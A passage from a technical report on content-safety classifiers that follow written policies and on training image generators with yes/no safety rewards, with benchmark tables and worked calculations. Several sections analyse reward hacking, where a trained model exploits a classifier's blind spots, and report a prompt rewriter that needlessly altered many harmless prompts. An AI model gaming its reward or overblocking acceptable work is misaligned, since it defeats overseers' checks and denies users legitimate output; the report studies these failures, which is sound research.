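For an anatomical diagram that includes genitals, the models would mark exposed genitals and a medical or educational purpose as present, and all other attributes as absent. The two policies use these same attributes but give the diagram different labels. The family policy blocks exposed genitals without exception, so the diagram is unsafe. The medical policy blocks them only if the image has no medical or educational purpose, so the diagram is safe.

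PolicyShiftBench has five nudity policies. Their rules would give these labels to the diagram and two other invented images:

| Image | Medical | Family | Social media | Lingerie shop | Creative community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical diagram | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Nude oil painting | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Photograph of swimwear | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

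The medical policy allows the diagram and blocks the painting, while the social media policy does the opposite. So the policies differ in more than strictness, as Australian and Swedish film ratings do. In the benchmark itself, 262 of the 265 images are safe under at least one set of policies and unsafe under another.

That share is a poor guide to images in general, because Song and colleagues deliberately chose images near the boundaries of their policies. Most holiday photographs, for example, would be allowed under nearly all of those policies.

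Age-rating questionnaires for games use the same design. Its main advantage is that anyone can trace a label back to an attribute and a rule. If a label is wrong, a reviewer can find out whether the models assigned the wrong attribute or the rule was bad.

The attributes may still contain errors. The three models gave the same answer 97.5 per cent of the time, but most of the 53 attributes are absent from most images, so the models could reach much of that agreement by answering no. Human reviewers judged 95 per cent of the final labels reasonable, which is a better check. The rules also have faults. For example, the social media policy lists medical and educational content as allowed, but its program blocks the anatomical diagram, so a classifier that followed the written policy would be marked wrong.

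Meta has tried a similar separation using free text instead of fixed questions. In Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026), *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, one model writes a summary of the content and a second, which sees only the summary, applies the policy. Meta can then change the policy without retraining the whole system. But if the summary leaves out a detail that a new policy forbids, the second model can't recover it. Ahmed, Qin and Huang reduce this risk by training the first model to write summaries that are useful for applying the policies, but this also makes the summaries more dependent on those policies.

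### Scoring both sides of a flip

A classifier can get a respectable F1 score on PolicyShiftBench while ignoring the policy. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged images that are really unsafe, with recall R, the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The correct answer to half the questions in PolicyShiftBench is "unsafe", so a classifier that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.67. GPT-5.4 has a lower F1 than this, at 0.58.

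Song and colleagues therefore added the Policy Shift Score. For each image in each risk category, they pair every question whose policy makes the image safe with every question whose policy makes it unsafe. The image's score is the share of pairs in which the classifier answers both questions correctly, and the final figure is the average over all images and categories.

Suppose a classifier is tested on the anatomical diagram under all five nudity policies. The diagram is safe under two and unsafe under three, which gives six pairs of one safe and one unsafe policy. A classifier that always answers "unsafe" gets three of the five questions right but none of the pairs. A classifier whose only mistake is blocking the diagram under the medical policy gets four questions and three pairs right, a paired score of 50 per cent.

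The table averages results for policies of the kind used in training and for policies the researchers held back. The first two rows come from calculations rather than tests.

| Classifier | Accuracy | F1 | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "unsafe" | 50 | 67 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8 | 36.1 | 4.5 |
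| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |
| People | 89.0 | 90.1 | Not reported |

Random guessing would get both halves of a pair right 25% of the time. The three specialised safety classifiers in the table score far below that, so they must usually give the same answer under both policies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scores below 25%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview clearly use the policy, but get only about half the pairs right. Their makers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

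The human reviewers, who did not see the correct labels, were 89 per cent accurate. The fair comparison is with PolicyShiftGuard's accuracy of 78 per cent, not its paired score of 72.

### How PolicyShiftGuard learns to use the policy

PolicyShiftGuard is the researchers' own classifier. It is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same model that Piao and colleagues used, which had a paired score of only 4.8. In the first stage of training, the researchers shuffled the order and numbering of the policies so that the model couldn't memorise where each rule appeared. In the second, they trained it on 1,908 pairs of questions. Each pair used a single image, and the answers differed only because the policy did.

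Part of the second stage is a penalty on each pair:

penalty = max(0, m − (s₁ − s₀))

Here s₁ is the model's score for "unsafe" under the policy that blocks the image, s₀ is its score under the policy that allows it, and m is the gap the researchers want between them. If m is 1, s₁ is 2.0 and s₀ is 1.8, the penalty is 0.8. If the policy has no effect on the model's score, s₁ and s₀ are equal and the penalty is 1. Without this term, the average F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2, although the training questions were the same.

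Larger models also did better, but size alone wasn't enough. A version of Qwen2.5-VL about ten times as large reached a paired score of 27.4 without special training. Letting one Qwen3.5 model reason before answering raised its paired score from 18.6 to 29.8, but each answer then took about 13 seconds, compared with 0.16 seconds for PolicyShiftGuard.

PolicyShiftGuard's accuracy fell from 86.3 per cent on the kinds of policy it had trained on to 69.9 per cent on the held-out kinds, where Gemini 3 Flash Preview reached 78.3 per cent. Most of the drop came from one policy, written for a bank's upload page, which blocks every image that *doesn't* contain an identity document or bank card, including landscapes and pictures of food. PolicyShiftGuard got 15 per cent of the questions on this policy right and Gemini 92 per cent. Without those questions, PolicyShiftGuard would have scored about 80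 per cent and Gemini about 76.

The paired score doesn't reflect this failure, because the correct answer to every question about the bank policy is "unsafe", which leaves no pairs to compare. The bank's rule is unusual in using "unsafe" to mean little more than "the wrong kind of picture", but a classifier that followed written instructions would have applied it, as Gemini mostly did.

There is better evidence that the training carries over to other people's policies. PolicyShiftGuard scored 61.7 on SafeEditBench, whose policies it had not trained on, compared with 48.7 for the original model. SafeGuard-VL did less well when tested on PolicyShiftBench. The version trained only with reinforcement learning had a paired score of 4.0, no better than the original model's 4.8. Rewarding correct answers one at a time apparently taught it little about how its answers should change when the policy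 changes.

### Current models on real posts

PolicyShiftBench consists of hard cases, so it can't show how often a classifier would make mistakes on a working platform. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 4,000 posts with text and images from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled each post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. Their reliability was 0.81, far higher than that of the untrained raters in DIVE, though the Bluesky posts were not chosen to divide opinion.

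The researchers varied how much of the policy each model received. The shortest version, at 242 words, only named and described the labels. Longer versions, of up to about 3,000 words, added the reasons for the policy, detailed rules and exceptions, or both. The detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25 per cent. Models given only the names of the labels flagged far more posts than people did.

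With the full policy, the results on 1,000 random posts were as follows:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Only 27 of the 1,000 posts were unsafe. Gemini 3.5 found about 18 of them and wrongly flagged about 15 others. With so few unsafe posts, a few different answers could change the models' ranking. The more reliable finding is that all the models caught far more harmful posts than Bluesky's system did, though with some false positives. None of the models flagged any of another 1,000 posts from verified news, academic and government accounts.

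Llama Guard again made little use of the policy. Its F1 on the random posts was 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose model it was built from, and it still scored lower when given the full policy.

Two models can also apply the same policy differently. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 usually chose the same label, but Qwen often chose "porn" for posts that Gemma labelled "sexual" or "figurative". Gemma also labelled some posts "rude" that Qwen labelled safe. When asked for reasons, Gemma cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen cited the exceptions to it. They may have relied on different parts of the policy, although a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

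An operator can give a classifier past decisions instead of written rules, much as a court relies on precedent. Majumdar and colleagues found that this worked almost as well as written rules for Gemini 3.5, with an F1 of 0.59, but cost about three times as much because the prompts were longer. *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (2025) tested a similar approach on UnsafeBench with only 16 labelled images per policy. Precedents could suit standards that people apply consistently but find hard to put into words, such as Justice Stewart's.

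Developers now release classifiers that accept custom policies as ready-made products. One is Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*), which takes text, an image and a policy, and answers "safe" or "unsafe" with optional reasons. It scored well on two tests of custom policies (an F1 of 0.85), but both used only text, so the score doesn't show how well it would apply a new policy to a picture. On images, its main weakness was flagging harmless forms and scanned documents, probably because they look like private records.

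### What a written policy leaves out

A classifier that follows a written policy partly solves the problem of context. In the report's notation, its label is y(x, p) instead of y(x), where p is the text of the policy. The policy can state which community's standards apply, as of what date and in what setting, so p can stand in for much of c, g and t. If the BBFC relaxes its rule on cannabis, an operator can edit a sentence of the policy instead of relabelling thousands of images. The tests suggest that the best current models can follow such changes fairly well, but that most specialised safety classifiers can't.

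Someone still has to write the policy, p. Google's Gemini generated the five policies in SafeEditBench. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o update SafeVision's policy when the model's mistakes during training involved content the policy didn't cover. Both methods are reasonable for an experiment, but neither gives the resulting rules any authority over real users. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow, so Majumdar and colleagues used those of Hive, the company whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels. Even the "full" policy in their study was therefore partly a substitute for Bluesky's own rules.

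When a policy misrepresents the people it is meant for, a more accurate classifier only enforces it more thoroughly. One of the cultural policies in PolicyShiftBench, called "India Friendly", blocks every picture of beef, although millions of Indians eat it. Another, meant for global advertising, blocks pork, beef, alcohol and tattoos because each offends people somewhere in the world. This global policy has the same effect as letting the strictest district in the United States decide what everyone may publish online.

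A policy also can't supply missing facts about a particular image. The medical policy in PolicyShiftBench makes an exception for images with a medical or educational purpose, but the models that recorded the attributes had to judge this "based ONLY on what you can see". That works for a labelled diagram, but the nude photograph would have the same attributes in a textbook and in an advertisement, so every policy would give it the same label in both. Some facts that mattered to film boards and courts are also missing from the image, including the tone of the scenes before a shot and the age of the person in a photograph.

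An operator can supply some of an image's context, for example by stating that it comes from page 212 of an anatomy textbook, but whether this helps depends on who provides the statement. A publisher's catalogue is fairly reliable, but if a site lets users describe their own uploads, anyone posting pornography can call it medical. The classifier would then apply the right policy to a false description, and improving how it interprets the policy wouldn't correct the error.

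## What a yes/no reward does to an image generator in theory

When a developer uses a classifier's labels as a reward, the classifier's mistakes change what the generator produces for everyone, whereas a site that wrongly blocks an upload affects only one image. A short calculation gives a rough estimate of how large the change will be.

### The best result training can reach

Let p(x) be the probability that the original generator produces image x, and q(x) the probability after training. Developers want a high reward, but they also want to keep most of what the original model learned about drawing faces, hands and landscapes. A standard way to combine these aims is to maximise

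average reward under q − b × KL(q‖p)

The KL divergence is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over the new generator's images. It is zero if training changes nothing and grows as the new generator becomes more different from the original. The number b sets how close the new generator must stay to the original.

At the best q, moving a little probability from one image to another can't raise the total. The quantity r(x) − b log(q(x)/p(x)), where r(x) is the reward, must therefore be the same for every image. Rearranging gives

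q(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x)/b) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that no other q does as well. The formula is older than image generators. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to control theory in the 2000s and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

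### A worked example

Suppose the reward is 1 for an unflagged image and 0 for a flagged one, and b is 0.2. Each unflagged image gets a weight of exp(1/0.2), or about 148, and each flagged image a weight of exp(0), or 1. Suppose also that the classifier flags 10 per cent of the original output, consisting of harmful images (6 per cent of the output) and acceptable medical images and art (4 per cent). It misses other harmful images that make up 2 per cent of the output.

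| Type of image | Share before | Share × weight | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 6% | 0.06 | 0.04% |
| Acceptable, flagged | 4% | 0.04 | 0.03% |
| Harmful, missed | 2% | 2.97 | 2.2% |
| Acceptable, unflagged | 88% | 130.60 | 97.7% |

Training reduces harmful images from 8 per cent of the output to about 2.3 per cent. But the medical images and art that the classifier flags become about 134 times rarer, as do the harmful images it flags. The harmful images it misses become slightly more common, because training raises the probability of everything the classifier passes by the same proportion. If the developer measures success with the same classifier, it will flag only 0.07 per cent of the new output, about a thirtieth of the true rate of harm.

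Changing b doesn't help with the misses. At b = 1, the flagged share falls only to 3.9 per cent. As b approaches zero, the flagged share also approaches zero, and the missed share approaches 2/0.9, or 2.2 per cent. A small b also reduces the variety of images and can make training unstable, according to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025).

The example treats all the generator's output as one pool, but the formula applies to each prompt separately. If someone asks for an anatomical drawing and the classifier flags 95 per cent of the results, training lowers that share only to about 11 per cent. If the classifier flags every result, the ideal solution is to change nothing, because the penalty prevents the model from producing anything it never produced before. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves this for language models. Specialised medical prompts might therefore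 lose less than the table suggests. But in practice one network handles all the prompts, so training on pornographic prompts can also change the response to medical ones.

Developers don't always include the penalty. The training objective in the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) has one, but the corresponding formula in the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) doesn't. The KL divergence is very hard to calculate for generators that work by removing noise. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers therefore often ignore or approximate it, and that ignoring it makes large-scale training unstable.

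Even a penalty may restrain the generator less than it appears to, because some methods keep replacing the original model in the formula with the latest trained version. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) warns that the changes can then accumulate. In the example, two full rounds at b = 0.2 have the same effect as one round at b = 0.1, and would reduce acceptable flagged images from 4 per cent of the output to about two in a million.

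### Why a filter's mistakes are easier to correct

A filter on the original generator could produce exactly the same mix of images. Anil and colleagues restate the known result that randomly rejecting images from that generator gives the distribution in the formula. Here, the filter would keep every unflagged image and one in 148 flagged images.

A filter differs in practice because it judges an image that already exists. The operator can keep a record of the blocked drawing, and the illustrator who asked for it can appeal. A reviewer can release that drawing and keep pornography blocked. If the operator changes the rule to allow such drawings, the filter will allow the next one.

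After training, there is usually no drawing to release, because the generator rarely makes acceptable images that would be flagged. Their share of its output falls from one in 25 to about one in 3,300. The illustrator may get a figure covered by a sheet, with no sign that a safety rule was involved. To correct the mistake, the developer has to retrain the generator or go back to an older version.

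Training is harder to undo than an output filter, which users can simply switch off. This is an advantage when the label is right, so a developer who publishes a model's files may accept some permanent mistakes to get that protection.

### No preference on the same side of the threshold

A yes/no reward is the same for every unflagged image. Suppose a classifier flags images that score above 0.5, and the original generator produces a landscape scoring 0.01 ten times as often as a sexualised picture scoring 0.49. After ideal training, it still produces the landscape ten times as often. A nude statue scoring 0.51 is also penalised as much as a picture of torture scoring 0.99.

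The label alone does not push the generator towards the threshold. But developers usually also reward images for matching the prompt. If the prompt is for pornography, the most explicit picture that the classifier still passes may earn the highest combined reward. Studios similarly edit films to fall just under a stricter rating.

Without the penalty, varied images get no more reward than identical ones. A generator that answers every prompt with the same grey square gets a perfect safety reward if the classifier never flags the square. Dymetman calls this a degeneracy because infinitely many generators share the top score. Among these, the penalty favours the one that keeps unflagged images in their original proportions, but a real model may be unable to represent that distribution.

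Dymetman illustrates this with a tiny model that writes three-symbol sequences, nine of which earn a reward of 1. The model generates the third symbol without access to the first, so it can't reproduce the ideal mix. After training, it put 97 per cent of its probability on three of the nine sequences at b = 0.2, and on just one at b = 0.1. Image generators work differently, so this is only a warning that a small b can reduce variety.

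Anil and colleagues use a partial remedy when generating molecules. If several acceptable samples are duplicates, they keep only one for training. The developer of an image generator could do something similar with near-identical pictures, but would have to decide what counts as a duplicate.

### When every sample gets the same reward

Methods that compare several images from one prompt have a further weakness. Kumar and colleagues use the common formula

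advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a small constant)

Training makes an image more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the classifier flags one of eight images, the flagged image has an advantage of about −2.65 and the other seven have about +0.38. If the classifier missed a harmful image among those seven, that image gets the same positive advantage as the harmless ones.

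If all eight images in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing about safety from that group. When each image has a 10 per cent chance of being flagged, all eight pass in about 43 per cent of groups. Once training lowers that chance to 1 per cent, all eight pass in about 92 per cent of groups, so most of the computing time produces no safety signal.

That mainly wastes computation, since there may be little left to correct. A prompt that nearly always produces flagged images is a bigger problem. If the classifier flags 95 per cent of the prompt's images, all eight get a reward of 0 in about 66 per cent of groups. Some of those images may be much milder than others, but because they all get the same reward, the generator isn't trained towards the milder ones.

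### Learning the classifier's mistakes

In the ideal formula, the share of harmful images that the classifier misses grows only from 2 to 2.2 per cent. Real training can increase it more, because each update affects many images at once. Suppose a classifier recognises nudity in bright light but often misses it in dim light. An update that makes bright nudes less likely could make dim ones more likely. If a tenth of the probability removed from the harmful images it flags went to those it misses, the missed share would rise to about 2.6 per cent, and the average reward would be just as high.

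Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or reward hacking. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in language models in 2022. They used a large scoring model in place of human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. When they optimised text against a smaller model, that model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses the same problem for a checker that returns only 0 or 1. Suppose the share of outputs that pass rises from 90 to 95 per cent, while the share of passing outputs that are wrong rises from 2.2 to 10 per cent. The reward has risen, but correct outputs have fallen from 88 to 85.5 per cent of the total. Correct outputs become rarer whenever the growing share of errors removes more of them than the rising pass rate adds. As errors become more common,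 they also have more influence on the next update, so they can reinforce themselves.

The analysis leaves out the closeness penalty and assumes that the checker never rejects a correct output. Even so, Moya and colleagues prove that the training record can't be used to tell which passing outputs are wrong. The record contains the outputs, the labels and the resulting updates, all of which would be the same if every passing output were correct, so more data from the same checker wouldn't help.

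Their remedy is to have people audit some of the passing outputs and use the results to correct the updates. In a test with a language model, this reversed a fall in correctness. For an image generator, the audit has to include unflagged images, because a reviewer who saw only flagged images would miss the harmful ones that passed. In the worked example, a random 1,000 unflagged images would contain about 22 harmful ones after training.

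Studies of image quality show that the problem also occurs in image generators. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small generator on several rewards. A reward based on human preferences led to oversaturated, unrealistic colours. Rewards for including the requested objects led to simpler scenes. All of the rewards allowed duplicated limbs and distorted objects, and combining two rewards only partly helped. *NormGuard* (2026) also lists over-sharpening and unnatural lighting among the side effects of such training. Some developers stop training early, but *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that this does not remove the cause.

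A finer score is useful only if the extra detail is accurate. Hong and colleagues gave the scoring models 202 pairs of images, each with one clean picture and one with visible defects. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, but it scored the clean picture higher in 46 of the other 59. The human-preference model never gave a tie, but it scored the clean picture higher in only 108 of the 202 pairs, little better than chance.

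### Other rewards applied to the same example

The next table applies different rewards to the original mix of 6, 4, 2 and 88 per cent. Each uses b = 0.2 except the cap, which determines its own b. The scores and group ratings are invented, so the table shows how each design works but not which would work best in practice.

| Reward | Harmful, flagged | Acceptable, flagged | Harmful, missed | Acceptable, unflagged |
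|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no label | 0.04% | 0.03% | 2.2% | 97.7% |
| Graded score | 0.12% | 0.37% | 0.50% | 99.0% |
| Attributes with context rules | 0.04% | 4.3% | 2.1% | 93.6% |
| Cap of 1% on flagged images | 0.60% | 0.40% | 2.2% | 96.8% |
| Average of group ratings | 0.05% | 1.3% | 0.64% | 98.0% |
| Lowest group rating | 0.05% | 0.03% | 0.02% | 99.9% |

For the graded score, the table assumes safety scores of 0.1 for harmful flagged images, 0.4 for acceptable flagged ones, 0.6 for missed harm and 0.9 for everything else. The missed images fall to a quarter of their original share because the classifier scored them lower than the acceptable images it didn't flag. More of the medical images and art remain than with a yes/no label, but over 90 per cent still disappear.

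A graded score also discourages images that nobody objects to. If a beach photograph scores 0.8 and a landscape scores 1, the beach photograph becomes 63 per cent less common relative to the landscape. The generator can always gain by raising the score a little, which gives it more opportunities to exploit the classifier's quirks.

Group comparisons can make this worse, because a meaningless difference in scores can influence the generator as much as a real violation. If seven images score 0.91 and one scores 0.90, their advantages are almost the same as if the classifier had passed seven and flagged one.

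Developers usually add other scores to prevent a loss of quality, and they have to choose how to weight them. Han and Lee reward the final image for beauty and for matching the prompt, and subtract a penalty for unsafe content. If all three had a weight of 1, a change that raised the unsafe score by 0.3 and the beauty score by 0.4 would still increase the total reward. A large enough safety weight would make the same change reduce it.

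**Attributes with context rules.** The reward comes from a description of the image and a rule, as in PolicyShiftGuard's test set. The rule forbids exposed genitals except in medical images and art. If the exceptions are all applied correctly, the acceptable 4 per cent of images get a reward of 1 and their share rises to about 4.3 per cent, while the harmful flagged images still almost disappear. Harm that the attributes don't cover stays at about 2 per cent.

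The developer needs labels for each attribute and someone to write the exceptions. The exceptions also create a loophole. Suppose a tenth of the harmful flagged images, or 0.6 per cent of all output, look medical enough to be exempt. Training would raise their share to about 0.63 per cent instead of nearly eliminating them. The generator might also learn to add anatomical labels to pornography. Auditing the exempt images would catch some of these cases.

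**A cap on the harm rate.** A developer can also decide how many flagged images to tolerate and maximise quality within that limit. For a yes/no reward, Dymetman gives a formula linking b to a target pass rate m, where a is the original pass rate:

1/b = log(m/(1 − m)) + log((1 − a)/a)

Raising the pass rate from 90 to 99 per cent requires b to be about 0.42. Flagged images then fall to 1 per cent of the output, made up of 0.6 percentage points of harmful images and 0.4 of acceptable ones. The table assumes equal quality in all four groups. If acceptable flagged images scored 0.5 higher on quality than harmful flagged ones, and the penalty for moving away from the original were also 0.5, the acceptable images would make up about 0.64 points of the 1 per cent and the harmful ones 0.36.

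The cap makes the trade-off explicit, and once the generator reaches the target, training no longer pushes it to produce fewer flagged images. But someone has to choose the limit, and it still applies to flagged images rather than harmful ones. In the example, the generator meets a 1 per cent cap while 2.8 per cent of its output is harmful. The right b also depends on how often the original generator passes, so the developer must estimate that rate first. A target of 90 per cent requires b to be about 0.23 if the original pass rate is 10 per cent, and about 0.45 if it is 50 per cent.

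### Hidden context in ratings

A reward can also come from human ratings, but the result depends on how the developer combines them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's ratings but isn't available to the model learning from them. This can include the rater's identity, instructions or purpose. In this report's notation, the ratings depend on c, g and t, but the reward model receives only x.

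Many reward models learn from people's choices between two outputs. Suppose 80 per cent of raters score a joke based on an ethnic stereotype 1 point higher than a neutral picture. The other 20 per cent belong to the group being mocked and score it 10 points lower. The joke's average score is 1.2 points lower than the picture's, but raters choose it in 80 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model ranks it higher.

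Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the usual method of learning from comparisons ranks outputs by a voting rule called the Borda count, which is an output's average chance of being preferred to the alternatives. This rule takes little account of how strongly people feel, and in general no method can recover the average strength of feeling from comparisons alone. People with extreme views aren't always right, so giving them less influence can be useful, but it also hides serious harm to a minority.

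Their alternative is to predict a range of possible scores for each output instead of one number. They tested it on chatbot answers, half of which people had compared for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The reward model's training data didn't show which quality the raters had judged. An ordinary model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1 per cent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one. For one model that predicted a range, the figure was 32.1 per cent using its average score and 13.4 per cent using the lowest 1 per cent of its predicted range, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness in the second case.

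The improvement therefore came from treating disputed answers cautiously. With images, the same caution could remove stereotypes that most raters overlook, but also nude art that a minority dislikes.

### Keeping the spread of opinion

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways for one system to serve people with different values:

- An Overton-pluralistic system presents the whole range of reasonable answers.
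- A steerably pluralistic system follows the values or perspective that someone selects.
- A distributionally pluralistic system gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Steering, which resembles giving a classifier a policy, seems the best fit for image safety. Matching a population's views is riskier. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that such a system will repeat common views even when they are harmful, and that its randomness makes it unsuitable where an operator needs tight control.

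They also propose modelling each rater, or juror, separately and then combining the predictions with an explicit formula. One family of formulas has a setting, α. The formula takes the ordinary average when α = 0 and gives more influence to the least satisfied people as α rises, until only the lowest rating counts.

The last two rows of the table apply this idea to four groups of equal size. All four rate the harmful flagged images 0 and the ordinary images 1. One group objects to the nude art and medical images, and a different group objects to the missed images, which stereotype its members. In each case, the objecting group gives a 0 and the other three give a 1. The average is 0.75 for both kinds of disputed image, so both become rarer but neither disappears. At α = 0.5, the combined rating falls to about 0.56. If only the lowest rating counts, both kinds almost vanish.

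Neither formula protects the art while removing the stereotypes. A developer could do both by giving the people depicted more say over stereotypes than other groups have over nudity. The separate ratings make this possible, but they don't determine whether it is fair. Sorensen and colleagues warn that some formulas allow a majority to dominate, while others give too much influence to fanatics.

Collecting the ratings is expensive. Rastogi and colleagues collected about 32 ratings per image for DIVE, and at that rate 100,000 images would need about 3.2 million. A model can predict some of the missing ratings, but its predictions may be least reliable for small groups.

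Adding a second yes/no label with a different threshold can recover some of the information that a single label loses. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparisons alone can't determine both the average and the spread of people's scores, but that adding yes/no labels at two thresholds can if the scores follow a bell curve. Suppose 84 per cent of people rate an image's harm above 2 and 16 per cent rate it above 4. The average is then 3 and the standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69 and 31 per cent, the average is still 3 but the standard deviation is 2. A single label with a threshold at 3 would split people evenly in both cases. Fang and colleagues tested the method on text, using labels from other models, so it isn't yet clear how well it would recover real disagreement about images.

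*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai et al., 2026) already uses predicted score distributions to train an image generator. Its reward covers realism, beauty, physical plausibility and how well the image matches the prompt, but not harm. Most of the training images have only one human score, so the predicted spread reflects the model's uncertainty more than measured disagreement between people. *Z-Reward* collects several scores for each evaluation image and discards the highest and lowest. In a harm dataset, this could remove the score from the only person who recognised a slur.

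*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) learns a small set of reward functions that together explain people's conflicting choices, then trains a separate language model on each. The groups aren't defined in advance, so the developer doesn't have to ask raters about their ethnicity or religion, but does have to train several models and decide which one each user gets.

### Categories with no acceptable instance

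Defenders of a yes/no reward can reply that some categories, such as sexual images of real children, need nothing more. Sorensen and colleagues also accept that pluralism matters less where there is a single correct objective. A graded reward could even be harmful for such images, by teaching the generator that milder examples are partly acceptable.

This is a good argument for a yes/no rule, but the classifier can still make mistakes. It may flag a young-looking adult or an ordinary family photograph, and training would suppress those images along with the illegal ones. Someone would need to audit both flagged and unflagged images.

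Reward training also has a practical disadvantage for this category. The generator has to produce an image before the classifier can score it, and producing such an image may be a crime. The developer can remove the material from the training data and block requests for it without generating any examples.

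## Experiments that train image generators on a safety score

In theory, training an image generator on a classifier's labels makes everything the classifier flags rarer, including acceptable pictures. Three research groups have used safety scores to train versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators that anyone can download. Most of their test prompts came from I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts designed to elicit inappropriate pictures. All three groups report large falls in unsafe output but provide much less evidence about which acceptable pictures also became rarer.

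### Rewriting prompts with Q16 as the judge

Jeon and colleagues trained a separate model to rewrite the user's prompt and left the image generator unchanged. This rewriter, a version of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters, receives the original prompt and the picture the generator made from it. It either keeps the picture or writes a new prompt for another attempt, up to three times.

The rewriter first learned to imitate GPT-4.1's decisions on 3,390 I2P prompts and their pictures. GPT-4.1's instructions described it as an "extremely conservative content safety model with zero tolerance for questionable content". One example given to GPT-4.1 changed "veins on an arm forming a rose" to branches on an arm. This may have been meant to avoid a hint of self-harm, but a medical illustrator might want the veins. The rewriter therefore had a strict standard before reinforcement learning began.

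The reward for a picture has two parts:

reward = (1 − Q16 score) + β × text match

The text match is CLIP's measure of how well the picture fits the original prompt, and β sets its weight. Jeon and colleagues rewarded the rewriter for the improvement from one picture to the next, and gave it a bonus of 0.3 for keeping a picture. If Q16 gives the first picture 0.8 and a new prompt would lower that to 0.1, rewriting gains 0.7, which is more than the bonus. If the first picture scores 0.2, rewriting can gain at most 0.2 on safety, so the rewriter should normally keep it.

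The main test used 300 prompts and counted a picture as inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. The test is partly circular because Q16 also supplied the reward. A rewriter that learned to exploit Q16's mistakes can score as well as one that made the pictures harmless.

Jeon and colleagues therefore repeated the test with MHSC, a safety classifier they had not used in training. They also compared their rewriter with POSI, an earlier rewriter that uses only the text. The table shows the share of pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 that were flagged.

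| Prompts | Q16 or NudeNet | MHSC | MHSC, sexual prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 25% | 48% |
| Rewritten by POSI | 24% | 13% | 19% |
| New rewriter, one attempt | 18% | 14% | 27% |
| New rewriter, up to three attempts | 13% | 11% | 19% |

MHSC flags fewer pictures at baseline, so it is fairer to compare proportional falls. One attempt by the new rewriter cut the flagged share by 63 per cent in the main test and by 44 per cent under MHSC. Much of the improvement therefore remains under a second classifier. But under MHSC the new rewriter no longer beats POSI after one attempt, and it does clearly worse on sexual prompts. POSI's training had also used Q16, so the main test could favour both rewriters over the original prompts. Jeon and colleagues trained each model only once, so a difference of one percentage point is hard to interpret.

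The rewriter also changed many prompts that had caused no problem. Q16 and NudeNet passed 51 per cent of the original pictures, but the rewriter kept only 8 per cent at the first step, so it changed at least 43 per cent of all prompts even though their pictures had passed. A larger version, with 7 billion parameters, kept 37 per cent of the pictures. After one attempt, 19 per cent of its pictures were flagged, almost the same share as for the smaller version, so most of the smaller version's unnecessary rewriting added little safety.

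### Replacing the classifier with a safety direction

Kumar and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 itself, using add-on layers with less than 0.3 per cent as many parameters as the full model. Their reward uses HPSv2, a version of CLIP adapted to human preferences. HPSv2 turns each picture or phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar content.

The researchers averaged the embeddings of five safe phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and of three unsafe ones, such as "pornographic material". The direction from the unsafe average to the safe one is the safety direction, v. If a prompt's embedding u points away from v, the reward compares the picture with a safer version of the prompt:

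reward = i · (u + 0.5v) / L = (i · u + 0.5 × i · v) / L

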